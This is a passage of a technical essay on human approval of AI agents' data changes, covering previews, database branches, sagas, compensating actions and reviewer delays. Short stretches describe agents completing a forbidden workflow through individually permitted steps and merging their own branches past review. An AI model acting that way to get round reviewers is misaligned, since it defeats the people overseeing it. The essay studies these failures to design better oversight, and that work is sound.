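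A saved plan prevents changes other than the approved ones from running, but the data can still change after approval. Each line therefore needs a condition, such as "merge 8813 into 8812 if neither row has changed since 10:40". The file also needs protection, because HashiCorp warns that a saved plan holds sensitive values in readable form, and ours would contain customers' names and balances.

When nobody can list the steps in advance, the reviewer can approve limits instead. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026) describes an agent that runs experiments on a laboratory instrument. Before it starts, a person reviews and approves or denies, as a single package, the samples it may use, its objective, its budget of injections and a locked method. The agent then works without further questions, while the system checks every submission against those limits. For our job, the limits might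 be these 40 pairs, no payments and at most one email per customer. These would stop the agent from writing off a debt but would still let it merge the father with the son, because that pair is on the list.

### What to put on the screen

An accurate preview of 120 changes can still be useless if it lists them in the order they would run. Deletions should come first, because they are the hardest to reverse and leave nothing behind for anyone to notice later. The largest changes should come next, followed by the counts, which show when a job has grown. A reviewer who expected 40 merges will stop on seeing 4,000. Each line should also show how the system determined what it reports. For our job, after the agent has looked up the invoices and excluded those three accounts, the screen might begin like this.

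| What would happen | How the system knows |
|---|---|
| 37 customer rows disappear. Five of them hold store credit, at most $310 | It made the merges in a transaction and rolled back |
| Two pairs have different dates of birth | It read the current rows |
| 37 subscriptions end | It read their status at 10:40; the service may still refuse |
| 37 emails go out | It holds the finished texts |
| Three accounts stay as they are because of unpaid invoices | It read the invoices |

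The system should build these lines from its own records, since an agent that has misunderstood the job will also summarise it wrongly. It should also combine steps that matter only together. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that may send an auditor only summary totals. The agent asks to send the auditor a file, which looks harmless, but it built that file from the raw invoices several steps earlier.

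Eighty volunteers reviewed such requests. With a bare prompt, they approved 55.0% of the unsafe ones. They approved 32.5% when they saw the original instructions and a full chronological log, and 24.2% when the same facts were arranged around one sentence about the combined effect. Most of the improvement came from having the facts at all, and the drop from 32.5% to 24.2% could be due to chance. The sentence made no difference when the harm depended on a chain of several steps, as people approved 7 of 30 such requests with either display. For long chains, a preview may have to show the path from the raw invoices through each copy to the outgoing file.

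## Snapshot isolation and private branches

A dry run gives the reviewer a prediction of the agent's changes. If the agent instead works on a private copy of the data, the reviewer can examine the finished changes while everyone else keeps using the original. Databases have long given each short transaction something close to a private copy, under a rule called snapshot isolation. Newer systems support hours of such work by using branches, which are writable copies that share unchanged data with the original.

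### Reading from a fixed version

Berenson and colleagues (1995), in *A Critique of ANSI SQL Isolation Levels*, define snapshot isolation with two timestamps. A transaction gets a start timestamp before its first read. From then on it sees the data that others had committed by that time, plus its own changes, and nothing that others commit later. When it is ready to finish, it gets a commit timestamp, and the database checks whether anyone has changed the same data in between. Write $S_i$ and $C_i$ for the two timestamps of transaction $T_i$, and $W_i$ for the set of items it writes. $T_1$ has to abort if some committed $T_2$ satisfies

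$$S_1 < C_2 < C_1 \quad \text{and} \quad W_1 \cap W_2 \neq \emptyset.$$

Under the "first-committer-wins" rule, a transaction aborts if it changes a row that another transaction has changed and committed since the first one began. If an agent starts merging accounts 8812 and 8813 at 10:00, and a clerk saves a new phone number for 8812 at 10:01, the agent's transaction aborts because it also changes 8812. Without the rule, the agent could write the row back as it stood at 10:00 and erase the new number.

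### Write skew

The rule compares only what transactions write, so it misses conflicts that come from what they read. For example, suppose a company requires anyone with an unfinished order to keep at least one account open, and a customer with such an order has two open accounts, A and B. The agent closes A because B is open, while a clerk closes B because A is open. The two transactions write to different accounts, so the rule allows both, and the customer is left with no open account.

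| Time | Agent's transaction | Clerk's transaction |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | Starts, and reads that A and B are open | |
| 10:01 | | Starts, and reads that A and B are open |
| 10:02 | Closes A | |
| 10:03 | | Closes B |
| 10:04 | Commits | |
| 10:05 | | Commits |

The agent wrote only A and the clerk wrote only B, so the database finds no overlapping writes and lets both transactions commit. The customer now has an unfinished order and no open account. If the transactions had run one after the other, the second would have found only one open account and left it open. Database engineers call this write skew.

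Approval doesn't prevent this anomaly. A reviewer who looked at the agent's change at 10:03 would have seen "close A, B stays open", which was true in the agent's snapshot. The clerk's supervisor would have seen "close B, A stays open", which was true in the clerk's. Ports and Grittner (2012), in *Serializable Snapshot Isolation in PostgreSQL*, warn that such anomalies typically corrupt data silently, and that people often discover the damage much later and can't easily reproduce it. Grittner worked for the Wisconsin courts, whose databases record the status of warrants. More than 20 programmers were writing new queries for them, so nobody could check every pair of transactions by hand.

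One remedy is to lock both rows when reading them, but then the clerk has to wait for the agent's reviewer. Another is to make the two transactions write to the same row. If the company stores each customer's number of open accounts in one row, and everyone who closes an account must update that row, the first-committer rule rejects whichever transaction tries to commit second. *Aurora DSQL* (2026) describes a current production database that offers only snapshot isolation and whose customers rely on both remedies.

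PostgreSQL's serializable mode, which Ports and Grittner built, also tracks reads. The agent read B as it stood before the clerk closed it, so the agent must come first in any equivalent serial order. The clerk read A as it stood before the agent closed it, so the clerk must come first too. No order satisfies both conditions, so the database aborts one of the two transactions. Every anomaly under snapshot isolation contains two such dependencies in a row, so the database only watches for that pattern, although it sometimes aborts a harmless transaction. In their tests, the mode reduced performance by less than 7% compared with plain snapshot isolation. Both the agent and the clerk's program have to use serializable mode.

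Outdated reads can cause problems even when the agent that made them writes nothing. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) reports a test of snapshot isolation with agents running on OpenAI's GPT-4o. In 3 of 100 sessions of one workload, an agent read a support ticket, the ticket's author then changed it, and the agent's outdated judgement was passed on to other agents. The system missed this because it checked for conflicts only when an agent wrote something, so a better model wouldn't have fixed the problem. The same can happen with a reviewer, since reading a screen writes nothing that the database could check.

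### From a transaction to a branch

*BranchBench* (Ang, Durand and colleagues, 2026) explains why keeping one transaction open for hours works badly for an agent. The database has to keep old versions of rows for as long as the transaction might read them, which delays its routine cleanup. The transaction also has no name, disappears if its connection drops, and hides its changes from every other connection, so a reviewer can't look at them on another screen. It will probably be aborted too, because clerks who commit in seconds will have changed the same rows first. Berenson and colleagues expected this of long transactions that write.

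A branch has a name and lasts until someone merges or deletes it. Creating one copies almost nothing, thanks to a method called copy-on-write:

1. At first, the branch only points to the state of the original at that moment.
2. When the agent changes something, the system stores the new version in the branch and leaves the original alone.
3. When the agent reads, the system looks in the branch first and falls back on the original if the branch has no version of its own. A deletion leaves a marker, so that the deleted item doesn't reappear.
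4. At the end, someone discards the branch, which throws away the private versions, or merges it, which applies them to the original.

The agent sees the results of its own writes in the branch. After it merges accounts 8812 and 8813, a lookup returns one account, so the agent won't conclude that the merge failed and retry it, as it might after a simulated write.

The original may have changed by the time the branch is merged. *Git4Data* (Gou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that compares three versions of each row: the version at the branching point, the branch's version and the original's current version. If only one side has changed the row, the merge keeps that change. If both sides have changed it in different ways, the changes conflict, and the merge follows a policy that whoever runs it must choose in advance.

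### The merge as the approval point

Merging the branch is the natural point for a reviewer to approve or refuse the changes. All 40 account merges exist in the branch, and nobody outside has acted on them. The reviewer can read a list of changed rows, run queries, or open the company's software on the branch to see what the son would see when he logs in. Refusal discards the branch and leaves the original data unchanged. Approval applies the rows the reviewer inspected, so the model doesn't redo the task and possibly produce a different result.

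That last advantage depends on the conflict policy. Suppose the agent moves $310 of store credit from account 8813 to account 8812 in the branch, while a clerk saves a new phone number for 8812 in the original. Git4Data resolves conflicts by whole rows, so the two changes to 8812 conflict even though they affect different columns.

| Policy | What happens to 8812 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fail | The whole merge stops | Nothing changes, and someone has to look again |
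| Skip | The clerk's version stays | The spare row disappears, and the $310 with it |
| Accept | The agent's version replaces it | The old phone number returns |

Of the three, only "fail" sends conflicts the merge detects back to a person. But a conflict over one phone number can then block all 40 merges, which is a reason to give each pair of accounts its own branch.

A list of changed rows also omits any row the agent only read, so it would show that the agent closed account A but wouldn't show B. If the clerk has since closed B in the original, the merge finds no conflict. This is write skew again, but now it can happen over hours instead of minutes. Gou and colleagues list as an open problem that changes to separate rows can together break a rule that neither branch breaks alone. The shared count of open accounts wouldn't catch the clash in Git4Data, because both sides would have changed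 the count from two to one, and the merge accepts identical changes. The row that holds the count would also have to name the account that closed last, so that the two versions differ. Otherwise the agent has to record what each change relied on, such as "B is open", and the merge has to check it.

*GitLake* (Sheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes branches used this way at Bauplan, a company whose platform stores and processes large analytical tables. Agents work on branches, and people review the results and publish them by merging. But the paper's sample code also lets a program merge on its own once the run succeeds and its checks pass. A merge is therefore an approval point only if the agent lacks permission to perform it.

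They also searched a formal model of their design for errors and found a way for half-finished work to get past its protection and reach production. A failed run leaves its branch behind so that people can investigate. If another agent starts a new branch from that one and later merges it, the half-finished changes are merged too. In our job, an agent might crash after moving the orders from 8813 but before deleting the row, and a second agent that started from that branch to tidy up addresses would merge the unfinished work along with its own. A reviewer would notice only if the screen compared the new branch with production, because a comparison with its parent branch would show only the address changes.

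### How fast and how often

Branching files now takes very little time. *Fork, Explore, Commit* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) presents BranchFS, a file system in which each branch stores only the files that the agent has changed. Creating a branch took about 0.3 milliseconds whether the folder held 100 files or 10,000. Committing 1 MB of changes took 2.1 milliseconds, and discarding them took 0.9. Read speed was 19% of the ordinary file system's, or 82% with a shortcut for unchanged files. Neither slowdown matters much to an agent that waits seconds for each reply from its model.

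BranchFS avoids merge conflicts by making the original read-only while any branch exists. This suits an agent trying three repairs to a program in its own folder. In a shared folder, colleagues would have to stop editing until the reviewer answered, just as clerks have to wait for a prepared database. BranchFS is also stricter than snapshot isolation about how branches end, because the first branch to commit cancels all its siblings, even if they changed different files. Wang and Zheng designed it this way for picking one winner among several attempts. Combining the results of several branches is still future work, as is the part of their design that would make Linux reliably stop a discarded branch's programs.

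*Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes their later tool, which is closer to what a reviewer needs. It captures the file changes a command makes, then applies them, discards them or keeps them for inspection.

Branching has been more difficult with databases. Ang and colleagues tested six ways of branching a database on five kinds of agent work, and none finished all five within two hours. The two most capable systems, Neon and Dolt, failed for opposite reasons. Neon, a hosted version of PostgreSQL, gives each branch its own computing resources. Its reads stayed fast, but creating a branch took 25 times as long as in Dolt, and the service allowed only 20 active branches. Dolt, a database modelled on the version-control program Git, created branches almost instantly, but its reads became 5 to 4,000 times slower as branches and changes accumulated. In a search that required 1,000 steps,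 Neon completed 33 and Dolt 170.

These are hard tests of exploration, in which an agent tries hundreds of possibilities and keeps one. Cleaning up 40 accounts takes at most 40 branches, and a few seconds' delay in creating them hardly matters if a person then spends an hour reviewing the changes. The more serious problem for approvals is that, of these systems, only Dolt fully supported comparing and merging branches. Without a merge, the company would have to replace the original with the branch, losing every change the clerks had made since, or repeat the agent's work on the original, in which case the reviewer would have checked the first run and not the one that changed the original. The benchmark also had no other users changing the original, so it didn't test merging into a busy database.

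Git4Data closes much of the gap in speed. It branched a 100-gigabyte table in 0.2 seconds and used 314 kilobytes of extra storage, while a full copy took 115 seconds and 34 gigabytes. After an agent had changed 1,000 rows, listing the differences took 0.19 seconds and merging them 0.35 seconds. For a million changed rows, the times were 3.3 and 16 seconds. The same jobs written as ordinary queries took between five and eight minutes. In a test with 1,000 agents working at once on separate branches, Git4Data finished in 400 seconds, while Dolt hadn't finished after two hours.

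Agents seem to use branches heavily when they have them. *Supporting Our AI Overlords* (Liu, Ponnapalli et al., 2025) reports that agents at Neon created 20 times more branches and performed 50 times more rollbacks than people did. The paper doesn't give the period, the number of users or the counting method for these figures, so they support little more than a rough order of magnitude. If both ratios compare the same groups of agents and people, agents rolled back two and a half times as often per branch. That would fit a pattern of trying something, looking at the result and discarding it. A reviewer would then see only the branch the agent kept, which saves them a lot of reading but leaves the choice among the alternatives to the agent.

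In daily use, Bauplan's customers create hundreds of thousands of branches a week, and 95% of them take about 80 milliseconds or less to create. About ten merges in 100,000 conflict. This low rate wouldn't carry over to our customer database, because programs generate Bauplan's tables, and a conflict arises only when two parties change the same program at once. In shared program code, *AgenticFlict* (2026) found conflicts in 27.67% of the changes that coding agents proposed. Long reviews give conflicts more time to arise, and Sheng and colleagues expect human checking to become the bottleneck. A database can list a million changed rows in three seconds, far faster than a person can read them.

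### Data, files and memory together

An agent's work is rarely confined to one database. Suppose our agent runs a Python program that has loaded the 40 pairs into memory and records each finished pair in a file. After a bad start, the agent discards the database branch and begins again. The new branch contains account 8813 again, but the program's memory and the file still record its pair as merged, so the program skips it. The reviewer receives a branch with 39 merges and a progress file that lists 40.

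Branching the running program but not the database does more damage than branching only the database, because the copied program may still be connected to the original database and make its trial changes to live customer records. In *Agentic Data Environments*, Ang, Huang and colleagues (2026) describe both mistakes using an agent that tries out different table designs. Branching only the database leaves Python with outdated information about the tables, and branching only Python lets trial updates leak from one branch to another. They conclude that a correct branch must include everything the running session depends on, such as open files, stored settings and the data behind each connection. Copying the whole machine would be safe but slow, so the system has to work out what those dependencies are.

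*DeltaBox* (2026) describes the same problem with files and memory. If a system restores only the files, the running program's memory still holds contents that are no longer on the disk, and if it restores only the program, the files have changed since the program's state was saved.

Saving everything takes longer than branching a table, but the delay is still short for a reviewer. In early tests, a tool from Ang, Huang and colleagues saved a file system of any size in 66 milliseconds, and a gigabyte of memory and files in 1.46 seconds, compared with 8.84 seconds for an existing tool. *Chronos* (2026) branches several data stores together, which our job would need for the customer database and the warehouse's parcel records. A merge that reached only one of them would leave the kind of half-finished change that two-phase commit is meant to prevent.

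*CoAgent* (2026) reports that much of the live state agents work with, including production databases and running Kubernetes clusters, can't be branched. PostgreSQL 18 can make a quick copy on a suitable file system, but only while nobody else is connected to the database. A company that wants to branch its live data may have to move it to a system designed for branching.

### The payment service and the mailbox

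A branch doesn't include outside services such as the payment service or the customer's mailbox. If the agent cancels a subscription or sends an email while working in a branch, discarding the branch doesn't undo it. Wang and Zheng report the same limit in both their tools, which capture changes to files but not what a program sends over the network. Ang, Huang and colleagues see two possible solutions. Outside services could offer versions of their own data, or the system could imitate the services with recorded replies or a model. The first depends on other companies, and the second means that part of the branch again only predicts what the real services would do.

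*Planarian* (2026) presents a system that can restore a remote service's state after an agent has changed it, even if the service has no function for saving its state. That may be enough for a record in a remote database. But the change takes effect before the system reverses it, so a customer may already have read a cancellation notice sent in the meantime.

A branch therefore needs an outbox for everything that leaves the company. The agent writes its 40 emails to the outbox table in the branch, and the merge copies them into the original database's outbox, from which a separate program sends them. That program must never run on the branch. A new branch starts with a copy of every message waiting in the original, so a second sender would deliver those messages twice and send the agent's emails before anyone approved them. Triggers that notify outside services must stay off on the branch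 for the same reason.

A branch can be combined with two-phase commit for the cancellations, which need a clear reply before the account merge becomes final. The agent finishes its changes in the branch, and the reviewer takes as long as they need while the clerks keep working. If the reviewer approves, a program opens a transaction on the original database, applies the changes for one pair of accounts and stops if it finds a conflict. If there is no conflict, it runs two-phase commit for that pair, cancelling the spare subscription as the last step before the decision. This requires databases that can merge a branch inside a larger transaction. Clerks then usually wait a few seconds for two rows, instead of waiting for the whole review as they would with a prepared transaction.

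## Sagas: acting first and compensating later

A branch keeps an agent's changes private until a reviewer decides, but it can't include outside services. A saga lets the agent act immediately and get real replies from those services. It splits a long task into small transactions that commit one by one, and pairs each with a compensating action that makes up for the transaction's effects if the task fails later.

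### All the steps, or some steps and their compensations

Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *SAGAS*, proposed this for long transactions that tied up a database and kept shorter, more common ones waiting. Call the steps $T_1$ to $T_n$ and the compensating actions $C_1$ to $C_{n-1}$. The system guarantees that one of two sequences runs:

$$T_1, T_2, \ldots, T_n \qquad \text{or} \qquad T_1, \ldots, T_j, C_j, \ldots, C_1 \quad (0 \le j < n).$$

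Either every step commits, or the system stops after step $j$ and compensates for the completed steps in reverse order. Suppose a saga for one pair of accounts moves the parcels from account 8813 to account 8812, merges the two rows, cancels the spare subscription and emails the customer. If the payment service refuses the cancellation, the system restores the rows and then moves the parcels back. The order matters because the parcels can't return to account 8813 until it exists again.

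*Sagas* (Salem, 2018) defines the guarantee so that the number of steps compensated, $j$, is always smaller than the total number of steps, $n$. The system therefore never compensates for the last step. If a reviewer rejects a finished merge, the system won't undo it, because the saga is already complete. *Recovery within Long Running Transactions* (Colombo and Pace) describes the usual life cycle, in which the system stores each compensating action when its step succeeds and discards them all when the whole saga succeeds. A developer who wants a veto at the end therefore has to make the review the last step and supply a compensating action for the step before it.

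AWS's *Saga patterns* describes two ways to handle a failed step. Backward recovery compensates for the completed steps, while forward recovery retries the failed step and continues. Retrying suits a network fault, but an invalid payment calls for compensation. The saga can also replace the failed step with an alternative. In an example from *Global Scheduling for Flexible Transactions in Heterogeneous Distributed Database Systems* (Zhang, Nodine and Bhargava, 2001), a traveller who can't rent a car gets a limousine seat instead.

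When a step fails, the choice of how to recover can merit human review as much as the original request did. Microsoft's *Compensating Transaction Pattern* describes a customer who has booked three flights but can't get the hotel room. Microsoft recommends offering another hotel and letting the customer, rather than the system, decide whether to cancel the trip.

Sagas give up isolation, because everyone can see a step's effects as soon as it commits. The son may log in after the merge and read his father's orders before the system restores the rows. Other programs may also act on a change that the saga later undoes. In Colombo and Pace's example, one transfer pays 100 euros into an account and a second sends 90 euros on from it. If the first fails, the second may fail too.

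Microsoft's *Saga distributed transactions pattern* lists several partial remedies, including a "semantic lock", a mark in the data that shows other programs an update is unfinished. Unlike a database lock, this mark could let clerks correct a phone number while stopping them from closing the account. But the mark works only if every program respects it.

The choice between a saga and one long transaction also affects speed. *Consistency and Correctness in Data-Oriented Workflow Systems* reports tests of both on an online-shop workload. A single transaction for the whole workflow performed better when few programs needed the same data, while sagas performed better when many programs needed it or when steps took a long time, as a person's review would.

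### The point of no return

Zhang, Nodine and Bhargava sort the steps of such a task into three kinds:

- A compensatable step has a later action that can make up for it.
- A retriable step is certain to succeed if the system repeats it often enough. A bank deposit qualifies, because an account usually has no upper limit. A withdrawal doesn't, because the money may have run out.
- A pivot is neither. Nobody can undo the purchase of a nonrefundable plane ticket, and repeated attempts may never find a free seat.

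The compensatable steps should commit first, then the pivot, then the retriable steps. In this order, the saga can back out at any time before the pivot commits and can always finish afterward. A task with two pivots may get stuck between them, for the same reason that two irreversible effects can't be made atomic.

Microsoft calls the pivot "the point of no return". Its guidance concerns software failures, but the moment just before the pivot is also the natural point to ask for approval. The reviewer can see the real results of the earlier steps, and a refusal can still stop the irreversible step and let the system compensate for the earlier ones.

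In our job, the pivot is the cancellation. The payment service may refuse it, and a customer who loses an old price may not get it back. The saga above merged the rows before this point, so the son could have seen his father's orders while the reviewer was still reading. A better order leaves the merge until later:

| Step | Kind | If it fails or the reviewer refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Mark both accounts "merge pending" in both databases | Compensatable | Remove the marks |
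| The reviewer decides | Approval point | Remove the marks |
| Cancel the spare subscription | Pivot | If the service refuses, remove the marks |
| Move the parcels and merge the rows | Retriable | Try again |
| Email the customer | Retriable | Try again with the same idempotency key |

The merge is retriable only if nothing can block it permanently. The system should therefore try the merge in a transaction and roll it back before asking the reviewer. After that trial, the marks must prevent conflicting changes.

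Waghmare and Sufi point out that a compensatable action may affect people before anyone compensates for it. A mistaken charge can be refunded, but the customer may miss a rent payment before the refund arrives. The system should ask for approval before a step that could cause this kind of harm, even if the pivot comes much later.

Sometimes business practice puts the irreversible step too early. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (Bhatia and Neuman, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that pays a holding deposit to take a rental apartment off the market. The letting agency's agent then demands the user's full bank history and biometric ID. A security monitor stops the task without asking the user, which prevents a privacy violation but loses the deposit. Bhatia and Neuman argue that the user should decide before the task stops, since some people would rather share the documents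 or negotiate than lose the money.

An agent that picks its steps as it goes can't arrange them around a pivot in advance. The system can still stop it before any call that has no compensating action, if someone has classified the tools. In *CoAgent*, the developer builds each tool with three parts, which save what an undo will need, perform the action and reverse it. A tool that deletes a database first saves the database's structure and rows. Tools for sending mail or making payments carry an "unrecoverable" tag. *CoAgent* uses the tag to hold such calls until the agents ahead in line have committed, and a company could use the same tag to call in a reviewer. If our agent discovers after the cancellation that the customer is also owed a refund, the refund is a new irreversible effect and needs its own approval.

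### How compensation fails

Even a successful compensation can leave traces of the original action. Colombo and Pace distinguish a rollback, which leaves no evidence of that action, from a compensation, which adds a correction. For example, a bank transfer that is sent and then returned leaves two entries on the statement, even if nobody charges a fee.

Some of what an undo leaves behind is harmless, but some is easy to miss. Waghmare and Sufi created and then deleted a table in a SQLite database, which in one variant left behind an empty internal table. They also undid a Git commit that had completed a merge. This restored the files but not Git's record that a merge was in progress, so someone who continued from there could lose track of the merge.

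The compensating action can also fail. Formal models often assume it won't. Zhang, Nodine and Bhargava, for example, assume that a compensation will succeed if the system keeps trying. In *Static vs Dynamic SAGAs* (2010), a failed compensation is a "catastrophic event" that ends the whole process. But a compensation can fail for an ordinary reason. If a transfer puts $100 into the wrong account and the owner spends it, retrying can't recover the money without overdrawing the account.

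In practice, the system retries and then calls a human operator, as the software-architecture guide arc42 recommends. The operator has to take over a half-reversed task, perhaps at night. Bhatia and Neuman complain that current systems produce detailed logs for investigators but no summary for someone who must decide quickly. They want a short account of what finished, what was undone, what is pending and what cannot be reversed.

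Letting the model improvise the compensation is also risky because it can make a second mistake, such as sending a refund to the wrong account. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) criticises SagaLLM, an earlier saga system for agents, for relying on a language model to find the inputs for compensating calls. *POLAR* (2026) describes a system that works out a recovery sequence from a structured description of the tools before the agent acts, so a reviewer can inspect the recovery plan along with the request.

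Sometimes the agent isn't allowed to compensate. Our agent may have permission to cancel subscriptions, while only a manager can restore an old price. Delegation makes this worse. When the assistant in the rental example hands work to the agency's agent, it passes on a token that lists what the recipient may do, but not the plan that contains the compensating actions. Bhatia and Neuman propose including the compensating action in the token when someone issues it.

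*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) puts a similar rule into company policy: permission for an action implicitly covers its compensation, and actions that have no compensation need explicit permission. This avoids a second request when the agent needs to compensate, but approving a charge then also approves a possible refund. The reviewer should see both, and the permission should cover only a refund of that charge, because an agent with a general right to issue refunds can give away money.

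A step that seemed to fail may succeed after the system has compensated for it. Suppose the cancellation request times out, so the system treats it as failed and removes the "merge pending" marks. The delayed request then reaches the payment service, which cancels the subscription. The customer still has two accounts, one without its subscription, and the company's records show that the system abandoned the job cleanly. arc42 gives the example of a charge that arrives after its refund.

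Before deciding whether to compensate, the system should therefore repeat the request with the same key to find out what happened to it. arc42 also recommends testing that the result is still correct when the compensating message arrives before the original request. To pass this test, a service has to record the compensating message and ignore the original request when it arrives.

Finally, other people may have built on the step before the system reverses it. Waghmare and Sufi edited files as an agent might, added a later change by someone else, and then tried three ways of undoing the agent's edit:

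| Way of undoing | Later change in another paragraph | Later change on the same line |
|---|---|---|
| Restore the whole old file | Erases the later change | Erases the later change |
| Restore only if nobody has changed the file since | Stops and keeps the later change | Stops and keeps the later change |
| Merge the old, edited and current versions | Removes only the agent's edit | Stops and keeps the later change |

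Each result held for all four versions of the test file. A database test showed the same problem. Deleting a table the agent had created also deleted a row someone had added later. The database then looked exactly as it had before the agent started, so comparing it with the starting state would not have revealed the loss. In Git, a command that goes back one commit removed a colleague's newer commit from the branch and left the agent's commit in place.

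Version checks catch these direct clashes but miss indirect ones. *NaSh* (Gyawali, Kallas and colleagues, 2025), which proposes a command line that takes instructions in ordinary language, describes an agent that installs a software package. Someone then installs a second package that depends on it. Removing the first package breaks the second, even though the two installations may not have changed any of the same files.

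### Letting the agent act and judging the result

In *GOEX*, Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) made an early case for reviewing language-model agents after they act. At the time, people typically checked a model's code or proposed action before running it. They argued that code is hard to understand and its result is often much easier to judge. They compared this to tasting a cake instead of checking its recipe, though they accepted that an audit report might call for checking the process.

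The GoEX system runs an agent's action and then lets the user keep or undo it. For actions that may be impossible to undo, it relies on "damage confinement", which limits beforehand what the agent can reach.

To undo a call to a web service, GoEX looks for the reverse call in a table and asks the model to write one if the table has none. It then records whether the reversal worked. Patil and colleagues accept that the model may be wrong once for each new kind of call and let developers fill in the table themselves if they need a guarantee. In our job, that first mistake could leave a real customer without a subscription.

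For databases, GoEX offers two ways to undo a change. The model can write a reverse operation, which GoEX tests on a small imitation of the database, or GoEX can keep the transaction open until the user decides. Patil and colleagues say that only the open transaction guarantees reversal. But this works because the change hasn't committed yet, so it holds an effect for approval rather than compensating for it later.

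Damage confinement in GoEX is coarse. The program searches the user's request for the name of a service and unlocks only the matching credentials, so a request to send a Slack message doesn't give the agent access to a bank account. But this kind of confinement wouldn't prevent the mistake in the paper's running example, where an assistant that should email the user's boss instead sends a sensitive email to the wrong person. The assistant needs email access to do its job, and the user has only a short time to unsend the message.

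Judging afterwards does well on one of the five tests for an approval and poorly on most of the others:

| Test | When the person judges afterwards |
|---|---|
| Nothing that matters happens before the decision | It fails by design. Confinement only limits the damage |
| The reviewer sees the true effects | The results are real, which is better than a prediction. But a merged row doesn't show that the son has read his father's orders |
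| What runs is what the reviewer approved | The action has already run, so the undo is what has to match. If the data has changed since the reviewer looked, the refusal is stale |
| A refusal leaves the world clean | This holds only where exact restoration is possible |
| The reviewer really decides | Only if they look in time, because doing nothing keeps the change |

The last row reverses the safest rule for two-phase commit, under which the coordinator treats silence as a refusal. If a reviewer never opens the list of 40 finished merges, all 40 stand. Refusing also becomes harder as customers read their emails and place new orders. Patil and colleagues present no user study, so they leave open whether people catch more mistakes by looking at results.

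Bhatia and Neuman suggest that a system that can quietly reverse mistakes may also tempt developers to let agents guess more often and ask less. They compare this to the disputed idea that drivers with seat belts take more risks, and acknowledge that nobody has measured the effect in agent systems. As a precaution, they want every compensation to count against the record of the agent that caused it, even if the undo was perfect.

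Waghmare and Sufi suggest letting an agent act first only in narrow cases. Under their default policy, an agent can act and notify someone afterward if the action can be undone exactly. If the action can only be compensated for, the agent must ask first or stay within a budget that a person approved beforehand. It must ask each time about anything harder to reverse, and must never take an irreversible action on its own. An agent could therefore tidy a private file without asking. Our agent would have to ask before each cancellation, because only a manager can restore an old price.

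### Undo handlers with deadlines

A reviewer who judges afterwards needs to know what they can still undo, and for how long. Gyawali and colleagues propose that future services provide this information, though they have not built such a service. The service's developer would write an undo handler for each operation a program can call. Every reply would include an "undo context" with the conditions for undoing the call and the information needed to start. Some calls might be undoable only for a limited time, undoing others might return the goods but not the payment, and some might have no undo.

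If one service calls others to do its work, it combines their deadlines with its own and passes the result back to its caller. With its own limit $d_0$ and limits $d_1$ to $d_k$ from the services it called, the combined deadline could be the earliest:

$$D = \min(d_0, d_1, \ldots, d_k).$$

Suppose the payment service can restore a cancelled subscription at the old price for 24 hours, the warehouse can redirect parcels until a van leaves in four hours, and the mail service can recall a message for 30 seconds. The reviewer then has 30 seconds to undo everything. If the email waits in the outbox until after the review, the reviewer has four hours. Developers can use this calculation to decide which effect to hold back. During longer tasks, more of these deadlines can expire.

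A change becomes permanent when its undo deadline expires, whereas a reservation, such as a hotel's hold on a room, is cancelled when its time limit expires. A screen that shows "expires at 16:00" should therefore also show which of the two will happen if the reviewer does nothing.

NaSh could undo changes to files on the user's own computer without requiring services to change. Its design uses an "inverse overlay", in which the agent changes the real files and the system stores the old versions separately. Other programs can use the new files immediately, and the user can undo one command without undoing later ones, as long as the old versions remain on disk.

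Because outside calls lack this protection, NaSh would block them by default until the user approves them. To avoid a prompt for every call, Gyawali and colleagues suggest skipping each outside call and any code that needs its result, and running everything else. The system would prompt the user only when nothing more can run. In one data-analysis script, this would combine four requests into a single prompt.

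## Long tasks and slow reviewers

Haerder and Reuter expected a transaction to last a second at most. A reviewer needs minutes to read 40 merges, and a request that arrives after the reviewer has gone home waits until morning. Meanwhile, a prepared transaction keeps its rows locked, a preview or a branch falls behind the live data, and a saga's completed steps become harder to undo.

### How long people take to answer

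Recorded sessions with coding agents give some idea of the delay. SyFI TraceLab, a public collection of sessions with Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, measures how long the agent sits idle before each user message. The median is about 86 seconds, but one wait in ten lasts longer than about 15 minutes and one in a hundred longer than 11 hours. *Agentic Coding in the Wild* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), which studied a week of GitHub Copilot sessions, reports idle periods of about 4.1 minutes between the end of one request and the start of the next. Neither source measures approvals specifically, so these waits may include time the user spent reading the result, planning the next task or taking a break.

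The mean wait in TraceLab is about 40 minutes, and the 4% to 5% of waits that last more than an hour account for roughly 90% of all idle time. If approvals followed the same pattern, setting a one-hour deadline would mean refusing those requests, and would cut the total time that locks are held by about five sixths.

A busy reviewer also takes longer to reach each request. Suppose one decision takes 4 minutes on average, so a reviewer can make 15 an hour. If requests arrive at random at a rate of $a$ an hour and reading times vary widely, the standard formula for a single queue gives an average time from request to decision of

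$$\frac{1}{15-a} \text{ hours}.$$

That is 12 minutes at 10 requests an hour and an hour at 14. *Queue & AI* (2026) models the same effect, in which closer checking of each AI draft uses up the reviewer's capacity and makes every other task wait longer. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) therefore recommends setting a maximum load for each reviewer and tracking the age of the approval queue. When the load is too high, the system should slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or bring in more reviewers.

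Many companies could tolerate the delay. In *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), 66% of the surveyed systems could take minutes or longer to respond, and the systems in 15 of 20 case studies could run without anyone waiting for the result. The harder problem is what happens to the data during the delay.

### What the wait does to each pattern

A lock held for 10 minutes instead of 10 milliseconds is held 60,000 times as long. Whether anyone notices depends on how often other people need the locked rows. Assume that, on average, someone else changes each of our 40 pairs of accounts once in five days, and that these changes are independent. Then $\lambda$, the rate of changes to any of the 40, is eight a day, and the chance of at least one change during a review of length $T$ is

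$$P = 1 - e^{-\lambda T}.$$

| Time until the decision | Chance that at least one pair changes | Average number of changed pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 86 seconds | 0.8% | 0.01 |
| 15 minutes | 8% | 0.08 |
| 30 minutes | 15% | 0.17 |
| 8 hours | 93% | 2.6 |

Real changes cluster in office hours, so eight hours during a working day would be worse than these figures, and eight hours overnight would be better.

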